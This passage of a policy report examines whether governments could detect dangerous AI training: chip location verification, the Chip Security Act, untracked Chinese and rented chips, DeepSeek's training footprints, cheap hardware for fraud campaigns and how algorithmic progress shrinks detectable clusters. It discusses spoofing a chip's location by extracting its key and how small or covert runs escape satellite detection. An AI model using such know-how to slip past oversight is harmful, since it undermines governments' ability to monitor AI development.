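A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Each server's reply time therefore defines a circle around it, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, which makes the circles larger than necessary. Delays can make a chip seem farther away but never closer, so a slow reply may only mean a slow network, but a quick one is good evidence that something is near the server.

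The reply also has to come from the right chip, so each chip would sign its replies with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart consider the main weakness to be that someone could extract the key and use another device to answer in the chip's place, giving a false location. They doubt that today's chips are secure enough against a determined state, and expect it would take two to five years to design better ones and make them a large share of the chips in use.

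*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this method with others, including video inspections and inventory software. It recommends timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. A single body would keep the record of where each chip should be, even after a resale. The authors conclude that the system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would produce useful leads. But they think its shortcomings are serious and have had too little attention.

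Leads alone would still be useful, because the authorities could investigate when a chip moved or stopped responding, without waiting for a tip or an odd customs record. Many unresponsive chips would be broken, switched off or under repair. If a million exported chips took part and 1% were unresponsive for such reasons on a given day, inspectors would have 10,000 to explain. They would need some way to choose among them, such as looking first for large groups that stopped responding together.

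#### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced a bill to require such checks in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the required mechanisms were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia may have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could track chips. They put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for confirmation, so his claim rests on the word of one of the bill's supporters.

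The committee's text leaves the method open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes wording that would let the Commerce Department accept "periodic" inspections instead of location signals. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. The department would also have up to a year to impose its requirement.

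By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported that the final text was still to come, and Congress had not yet voted on it.

The committee's version covers chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. An American developer could train a dangerous model in the United States on chips that were never subject to the requirement. The act is a tool for enforcing export rules, and would provide only part of the information that a treaty's chip register would need.

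### Chips outside the count

**Older chips.** Millions of chips were already in use before any tracking began, and they have no secure way to report their location. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count them and install cameras, or fit a tamper-proof device beside them, though the device would take one to three years to develop. They urge governments to start tracking resales early, because keeping track of a chip is easier than finding it later. Newer chips soon outnumber the old ones, as Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, but an old chip can still do as much work as when it was new.

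**Consumer chips.** Gaming computers have processors that can also run AI software. American export rules define the chips they cover by performance, or by whether the maker markets them for data centers, and officials have already had to revise the definition once. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring would become much harder and far more intrusive if people could combine gaming processors for a large training run. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to gather enough of these processors.

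China makes its own AI chips, outside the supply chain that the United States and its allies can monitor. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes a reported target of 400,000 Huawei Ascend chips for 2025, but also high defect rates. By the end of that year, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper. The factories are known, but inspectors could count their output only if China agreed.

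Controls may also encourage this untracked production. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, compares chips with satellites, which Congress put under munitions rules in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. The column reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and argues that American restrictions helped Chinese suppliers. China's own limits on Nvidia imports presumably helped them too, so the American restrictions may not explain all of the rise. If the column is right, stricter tracking of American chips would leave a growing share of the world's chips outside the register.

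One of the two bills that accompany the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act, would apply further up the supply chain. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that this bill would restrict sales of lithography and etching machines to China and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar rules.

**Rented chips.** Chinese companies can generally rent American chips in data centers abroad without breaking export rules. This is one reason estimates of China's computing power differ so much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and foreign rentals, while Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million excludes both. A location check on a rented chip would show it in its expected location regardless of who was using it.

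## DeepSeek-V3: a leading model trained on a modest cluster

Satellite searches and chip registers work best against projects that need many chips. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model trained on 2,048 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to work out roughly what the training run would have looked like from outside.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of the time, though it scored lower on factual questions in English. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but it is still a useful case because most developers of leading models disclose much less about their training than DeepSeek did.

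### The trace of one run

The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules. The cluster had 256 servers with eight chips each. The last column below assumes that every stage used the whole cluster.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Days on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 54 |
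| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 2.4 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | 57 |

A common rule of thumb gives the computing work in the main run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token (a word or a piece of one), training takes about two operations per active parameter, or weight, to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, so only 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

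The chip-hours provide a check on this figure. Spread over 2,664,000 chip-hours, the work comes to about 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, about a third of the chip's top speed at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives 30–40% as typical for large training runs. DeepSeek did most of the calculations at 8-bit precision, where the top speed is twice as high, so its chips were further from their limit than this comparison suggests. Still, the numbers are consistent with each other. Anyone can confirm the parameter count from the published weights, but the only source for the token count and the chip-hours is DeepSeek itself.

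The run fell below two regulatory thresholds. It used about a thirtieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the 2023 American executive order, and a third of the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the European Union's AI Act treats a model as a possible systemic risk.

At about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, the cluster would have drawn about 2.7 megawatts. Cooling and other losses might bring that to between 3.2 and 3.7 megawatts. Clymer's program missed every data center in its small sample below 10 megawatts, a level well above this cluster's. The largest one it missed was close to the cluster's size, at 3.2 megawatts. In a building of its own, the cluster could have passed for a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. If it shared a larger data center with other computers, the site would have been easier to find, but the training run would have been no easier to detect.

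DeepSeek-V3's training cluster had only slightly more chips than the 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global smuggling case. A cluster that small would not be noticeable in an estimate of the world's total chips.

### How DeepSeek economised

Using every parameter for every token would have taken about 18 times as much compute, although probably nobody would have built so large a model that way. DeepSeek also saved time by using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles a chip's theoretical speed. Its engineers first tested this on two smaller models, over about a trillion tokens, and found that the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with more precise arithmetic.

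The slow links between chips were a harder problem. Because the specialised parts of the network were spread over many servers, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. The engineers had the chips calculate on one batch while transferring data for another, and they limited each token to four servers. Better software thus made up for part of the restriction that the export rules had placed on these links.

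Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which also came out in 2024 with open weights, took about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, about twelve times as much as V3. DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed the other open models it tested.

### The company behind the run

DeepSeek's $5.576 million is what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training alone. It excludes staff and the purchase of the chips, and the company stated that it had also left out earlier research and experiments. The figure still became famous as the price of a leading AI model, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that it was a fiftieth of what comparable models cost.

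DeepSeek had access to far more than 2,048 chips. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and the two companies share computers. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the two companies had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and had invested more than $500 million in chips. heise online's *DeepSeek* gives SemiAnalysis's total as about 60,000: 10,000 older A100s, 10,000 H100s from the grey market, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. TechSpot, summarising the same analysis, describes many of the H20s as still on order.

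Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, claimed on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise online suspects a misunderstanding, because the H100, H800 and H20 all belong to the Hopper generation. The difference matters for training because the H20 is a much weaker chip. None of these figures comes from an inventory, and they could all be wrong.

If SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips is about right, V3's cluster was about 4% of them. At 1.3 kilowatts each, the 50,000 chips would draw 65 megawatts, and analysts could probably spot them from space if they were all in one place. According to TechSpot, however, they were spread over several locations and were also used for trading, research and serving customers.

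The final run also depended on earlier work that left its own traces, because DeepSeek had already tested much of V3's design in a previous model, V2. A covert group starting from nothing would have to run similar experiments, which would require more chips and more people who might talk. A group that had read DeepSeek's report could skip some of those experiments.

DeepSeek announced the model, described its hardware and let anyone download the weights. V3 is evidence that a nearly leading model could come from a cluster too small for the satellite methods tested so far to detect, but not that anyone has trained such a model in secret or that an intelligence agency would have missed the attempt.

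### Reasoning training on 512 chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company made it by post-training V3's base model, the version produced by the main training run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, which DeepSeek first used on an experimental version called R1-Zero.

The model writes 16 answers to each question. A program checks them, for example by comparing the final number in a mathematical problem with the known solution, and gives each answer a reward. The training algorithm then calculates

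advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

and adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. After 10,400 rounds of this, with 32 questions in each, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

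Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s. Training R1 took another 80 hours on the same chips, plus 5,000 chip-hours to generate examples for it. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, about 5% of what V3 took. The 512 chips would have drawn about 0.7 megawatts for less than two weeks.

Epoch AI had estimated about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and $1 million, or 20% of the cost of V3's main run. The dollar estimate is over three times DeepSeek's own figure, but it is still well below the tens of millions that leading companies often spend on a main run, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*.

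Some reasoning models took far less. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI estimates that this kind of training used under 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which a single H100 running at 30% of its top speed could do in about four days. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the costs of several academic projects, including a small model called DeepScaleR, which took 3,800 hours on A100s, or about $4,500. Eight chips could do that much work in about 20 days, and no outside sign would distinguish them from other office equipment.

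#### Why a strong model has to come first

This low-compute training can't replace the main run, because the advantage formula compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model with a 15.6% chance of success on each attempt will get at least one right answer in about 93% of groups. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, it will do so in fewer than 2% of groups, and most of the computation will be wasted.

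*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* goes further and argues that this training mainly selects among abilities a model already has, rather than teaching it new ones. If so, the base model limits what a small group can achieve this way.

An essay that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind also holds that reasoning training needs a strong base model. Once that exists, the essay argues, each operation of reasoning training adds much more ability than one of further pre-training (the main run). It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that the company probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science and o1 scored 77%, with extra compute that was likely under 10% of the original run. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, so this comparison is less certain than DeepSeek's.

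The low figures can also leave out compute that somebody else used. Microsoft and Nvidia trained their reasoning models partly on worked solutions from other companies' reasoning models. This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1 into six smaller models, which it released. A rule that counts only the student's training would miss the compute used to train the teacher.

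#### What released weights change

Anyone who downloads V3 gets the result of 2.8 million chip-hours of training without doing the main training run, which outsiders might have noticed. The same is true of downloading any finished model. R1's licence lets people use and modify R1 freely.

A released model can also run on very little hardware. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running one of DeepSeek's 2026 models on a single server with four accelerator cards, at about 89 tokens a second for one user.

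Publishing a model lets outsiders test it for dangerous abilities without the developer's permission, which they couldn't do if they didn't know it existed. But by the time they test it, other people will have copies.

Post-training a frontier model may not always take so little computing power. Epoch AI argued in its study of reasoning models that companies were increasing the computing used for this stage about tenfold every few months, and that it would soon reach the scale of their largest runs. A company competing for the best reasoning model would then leave a large trace again. R1 also writes much longer answers than V3, which moves some of the computing work from training to use. A group running thousands of copies at once would still need many chips.

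### Harm from small models

Some harmful uses need no new training. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the American research institute RAND Corporation, estimated how much hardware a person would need to cause harm with models that are already available. The estimate covers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

The study first collected test scores for more than 5,000 openly released language models. The model size needed to reach one middling score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may tune their models to do well on such tests, so a high score doesn't guarantee a useful model.

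Puri then simulated four campaigns, each based on a real case or type of fraud:

- Emails that impersonate colleagues, sent to about 1,000 employees, as in a 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million.
- About 65,000 social media posts in two weeks, as in a campaign around the Brexit referendum.
- About 100,000 fake nude images in roughly a month, for use in blackmail.
- Telephone fraud in a cloned voice that replies within seconds.

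For each campaign, Puri measured the work of producing text, images or speech on an Nvidia V100, an old data center chip. Puri then repeated the calculation in a simulation with different model sizes, message lengths and time limits, and raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for omitted tasks. Ten V100s were enough for the upper estimate of every campaign. Puri reports that such a system would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, and that a single Apple desktop chip could handle much of the estimated range.

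Lowering a compute threshold wouldn't solve this. Puri found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or training a system to recommend products, needed more compute than the campaigns. A threshold low enough to catch the fraudsters would have very poor specificity, because it would also catch laboratories and advertisers.

The simulations give strong evidence that small models take little compute to run, but they didn't test whether the campaigns would succeed. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out the campaigns, and the email case assumes that the attacker already controls company accounts. Fraud and fake images also differ from the catastrophic dangers that most proposals for watching data centers are meant to address. Puri suggests that someone designing a deadly pathogen might need equally little compute, but the study didn't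 simulate that, so it offers only weak evidence on whether small models could cause a catastrophe.

### DeepSeek's models of 2026

DeepSeek still publishes the figures needed for a rough estimate of its main runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor from September. The last column uses the same rule as for V3.

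| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP in the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| V4.1-Flash (2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

V4.1-Flash activates only 8 billion parameters when processing a user's text, but training probably uses all 16 billion. The estimates exclude post-training, which has become more elaborate. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined them into one.

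Parameter and token counts don't show how many chips DeepSeek used or for how long. If V4-Pro had trained for 54 days at V3's speed per chip, it would have needed about 6,000 H800s. They would have drawn nearly 8 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is close to the level at which satellite detection methods begin to work.

The gap between DeepSeek's training runs and the largest ones has probably widened. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025 and that their compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would have grown about eightfold in the year and a half between V3 and V4-Pro, while the compute for DeepSeek's main run grew only threefold. This assumes the trend continued, and leading companies seldom publish the figures needed to check this.

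The gap in ability looks smaller. DeepSeek's engineers judged V4-Pro to be about 3 to 6 months behind the best models on reasoning, though they compared it with models such as GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. They also report that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard tests of practical computer work but still trails on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. The abilities needed for those scientific tasks may matter most for the risk of biological weapons.

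DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's base model is about as capable as V4-Pro's, although its main training run used less than half the compute. V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s could have done that much computation in about ten weeks at V3's speed per chip.

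## How fast better algorithms shrink the signal

DeepSeek could train V3 on 2,048 chips partly because its engineers used methods that nobody had five years earlier. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a training method yields per unit of compute. As it improves, a project can reach the same capability with fewer chips, a smaller building and less electricity. The smallpox rash was as easy to recognise in 1977 as in 1967, but the physical trace of a given AI capability gets smaller every year. How long satellite pictures and chip counts stay useful depends on how fast that trace shrinks.

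### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually pick a performance target and work out how much compute methods from different years need to reach it. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular image recognition models and found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the answer depends heavily on the target. Newer methods look unimportant if early models could have reached the target with a little more compute, but seem to account for nearly all the progress if early models might have needed almost unlimited compute.

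Anson Ho and several co-authors applied the idea to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size and its training data:

loss = E + A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large both became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers treated each year's better methods as if they made the model and its data larger. If the effective N grows by a factor of e<sup>a</sup> a year and the effective D by e<sup>d</sup>, the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of e<sup>a+d</sup>, because compute is proportional to N × D. On data from 2012 to 2023, it fell about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 900 chips to train one year would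 take 300 the next and 100 the year after.

Loss is a narrow measure, and most tests of ability are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Their model assumes that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers then related capability to training compute F:

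capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For capability to stay the same, ln F must therefore fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means F falls by a factor of e<sup>1.77</sup>, or about 6.

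*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of the main estimates. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently, and estimates that the compute needed to match an existing ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute for the same ability |
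|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Main training runs, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Combined test scores | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | Combined test scores | About 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing ability, 2023–2025, post-training included | 16- to 60-fold |

Other estimates are near the bottom of this range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold a year. It also cites a study that used the prices of open models to estimate about threefold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

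### Why the estimates differ

The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The threefold figure leaves out post-training, and most of its data predates reasoning models. MIRI's figure includes both. It also measures catching up, which is probably easier than being first, because followers already know the ability is possible and can often learn from the leader's published methods or its model's answers.

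The estimated rate also depends on which models are compared. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model came out in July 2024, and five months later a DeepSeek model matched or beat it with a twelfth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall nearly 400-fold a year. It is more likely that Meta's model was an inefficient starting point than that algorithms improved so quickly.

Estimates vary widely even within one study. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only three model families, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family gave a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly fall, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and a 20-fold fall. A lower k means extra compute helps less, so better methods must explain more of the progress. Because k appears in an exponent, a small change in it has a large effect. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The bottom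 of their range, a factor of 1, would mean no progress in efficiency.

Test scores can also exaggerate progress. One reader of a copy of MIRI's post on the forum LessWrong argued that 16- to 60-fold was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests, and test questions leak into the training data. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, so running them uses up some of the compute saved in training. MIRI's author replied that training models to reason is an improvement in method like any other, but accepted that the extra compute needed to run them might make the comparison unfair. Whether compute is used for training or for running the model matters to an outside observer only if the group wants to run many copies.

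Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that compute requirements fall several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a group that reads every published paper could still be unable to train efficiently without that data.

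### From compute to megawatts

A cluster's power draw is the total computing work of a run, divided by the length of the run and by the work its chips do per unit of energy. Suppose that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor g each year, and that chips do h times as much work per watt each year. For a run of fixed length, the power needed after t years is

P = P<sub>0</sub> ÷ (g × h)<sup>t</sup>

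where P<sub>0</sub> is the power needed today. Turning this round gives the time until the power has fallen to P:

t = ln(P<sub>0</sub> ÷ P) ÷ ln(g × h)

The table assumes that h is 1.6. This fits the fourfold fall in power per H100-equivalent between Abilene's first building, finished in September 2025, and the one planned in Omaha for July 2028. That fall is about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. The Omaha figure is a projection, and the two sites use different kinds of chip.

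| Yearly fall in compute (g) | g × h | From 100 MW to 10 MW | From 100 MW to 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no better methods) | 1.6 | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3 | 4.8 | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 6 | 9.6 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 16 | 25.6 | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 60 | 96 | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |

If g is 3, a run that takes a 100-megawatt site today would need 10 megawatts in about eighteen months, which is near the limit of reliable satellite detection. In about three years, it would fit in a site that looks like a hotel.

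The estimates differ widely in their rates, but less in how soon the run would need only 10 megawatts instead of 100. Because each year's progress multiplies the last, that would take about eighteen months at a rate of 3 and about six months at a rate of 60, even though the second rate is twenty times as high. Without any better methods, more efficient chips would achieve the same reduction in about five years.

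A group that has to use old or smuggled chips doesn't benefit from better hardware, so its h is 1. At g = 3, its power draw would take 2.1 years to fall from 100 to 10 megawatts, instead of 1.5. But a group willing to train for twice as long can halve its power draw immediately. Better methods and chips would take a little over five months to do the same at g = 3.

### Where the extrapolation may fail

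The formula assumes that g is the same for large runs and small ones. Ho and colleagues made this assumption too, because they lacked the data to test it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt it. The paper compares newer methods with the LSTM, the type of language model that was common before 2017. At the performance a newer model could reach with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, all the innovations tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 7.9. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the paper estimates that total algorithmic progress might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

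If better methods help large runs most, part of the measured progress came from the growth of the runs, and a group that kept its runs small would see slower gains. But a run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP is about a billion times smaller than one of 10<sup>25</sup>, and a 10-megawatt cluster can still do frontier-scale work. The weak gains in the smallest runs may therefore be a poor guide to the gains such a cluster would see.

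Progress may also be uneven. The same study attributes 72% of the gain at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the design published in 2017 that nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022. A steady threefold rate could therefore be the average of several quiet years and one sudden jump. Inspectors who planned for the average would have more time than they expected in most years, but far too little in the year of the jump.

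A third weakness is that the estimates are based on average scores on tests, many of them in mathematics and reasoning. Nobody has measured g for the ability to help design a pathogen or break into a computer network. It could be higher or lower than the average, and the compute needed for an ability that depends on scarce expert data might fall only slowly.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how far the trend could go if nothing stops it. Monitoring compute would become infeasible if, for example, a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Such a chip draws less than a kilowatt. Under the formula with g = 3, the power needed for a 100-megawatt run falls to one kilowatt in a little over seven years. That is a 100,000-fold drop, and nobody knows whether the trend can continue that far.

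Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can recall a published method the way an inspector can confiscate a chip. He also warns that there may be no clear sign that a point of no return is near. A company can keep a new method secret, and outsiders would then overestimate how much compute a training run needs. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying an agreement on AI.

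### The largest developers usually get there first

A shrinking signal would matter less if the first project to reach a dangerous ability were nearly always large and visible. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that it usually will be. They distinguish two effects of falling costs.

The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training a model to identify 93% of the pictures in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, which helps large developers as well as small ones.

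Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups: large investors in compute, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little. The large investors reach a new ability first, followed later by the companies and eventually by the individuals and academics. By then the large investors have moved on to something more powerful, so they keep their lead even as their earlier abilities spread.

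The paper's analysis is in terms of money, but the formula for power gives the length of a larger developer's lead. A developer with a 10-megawatt site can match the present model of one with 100 megawatts once g × h has compounded to a tenfold saving. That takes a year and a half at g = 3 and six months at g = 60. Faster progress shortens the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its spread, though it doesn't let the smaller developer overtake the larger one.

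This makes the outlook for surveillance much more hopeful than the shrinking signal alone would suggest. The first case of each new danger would be in a large data center, where analysts can see the building and a government can question the company. Officials could then prepare for the smaller cases that follow, which they might never see. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the first case and the smaller ones a critical period. Governments could use it to build defences, such as software that finds security flaws before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues also suggest checks on orders for synthetic DNA and controls on laboratory equipment, which would make a biological weapon harder to build even with a model's help.

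#### Conditions and exceptions

The simple model assumes that each developer's budget stays constant, that everyone gets new methods at the same time, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions probably understate large developers' lead, because these developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret. The third is false whenever somebody publishes or steals a model's weights.

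Some dangers may not need a large training run. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, a language model of the same year. They note that similar tools could help people design a weapon. Someone could train a dangerous specialised model in a laboratory that no satellite would pick out.

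The leading developers' advantage also shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times a hobbyist's compute can do the task only slightly better. If a moderately capable model were already enough for some kind of attack, the leaders' stronger models would help only if they improved the defence. Improving it may be difficult in biology, because designing a toxic agent could be easier than finding a cure for it.

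Large developers may also slow down for safety, which would let others catch up. If a company judged a model uncontrollable and refused to release it, falling costs would still let someone less careful build the same model.

Finally, the first developer to build a dangerous ability may not be the first to notice it. Developers who don't test thoroughly may learn what their models can do only after many people have access, when part of the critical period has passed.

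### How much warning the lead provides

How far open models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best models gives a rough estimate of the critical period. DeepSeek's engineers judged their open model V4-Pro to be about 3 to 6 months behind the best models on reasoning. If a leading company's model showed a dangerous reasoning ability, governments might have 3 to 6 months before anyone could download a model with a similar ability.

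This is a developer's opinion of its own model, and the lag may be longer for expert scientific work, where DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash still trails. The warning time could also be longer because a company has a model for some time before releasing it. Governments benefit from that extra time only if the company tells them what it has found.

The leading companies are also close together. In late 2025 the top ten models that Ho and colleagues ranked were within about 0.2 units of one another on their capability scale. The best scores were rising by about 0.55 units a year, so that gap amounted to a little over four months of progress. A government that persuaded one company to hold back a dangerous model would probably have only a few months to persuade the company's rivals.

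Three to six months is a short time for current surveillance methods. The public learned of the largest chip-smuggling case about ten months after the deliveries. Three to six months is also shorter than most of the times in the power table. At g = 6, a tenfold smaller cluster would need about a year to reproduce today's leading model, but an open model might match it in half that time or less. A group that only wanted the ability could then download the open model. The shrinking size of training runs matters most for abilities that no open model has, or if companies stop publishing their best weights.

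### Who can find the improvements

A small group can copy any method that others have published. But it would have to find improvements itself if the leading companies kept theirs secret, or if governments stopped the large projects that now produce many of them. Researchers disagree about whether a group with little compute could find such improvements.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides algorithmic improvements into two kinds. Compute-independent improvements help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones give most of their benefit in large runs. The paper measures improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one's performance. The estimated gain is 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek used in V3. The paper classes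 both as compute-dependent. Layer normalization and rotary embeddings, two smaller changes classed as compute-independent, each have an estimated gain of about 1.7.

They then trained small models with different methods, one size with about 50 million parameters and the other with about 110 million.

| Method | Their classification | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
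| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. The two compute-dependent methods reduced efficiency in the smaller model but barely did so in the larger one, as the researchers had predicted. Josephson (2025), who worked on the project, draws a stronger conclusion from it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. If he is right, a group with a few chips could make modest improvements but would be unlikely to find an advance as large as the transformer.

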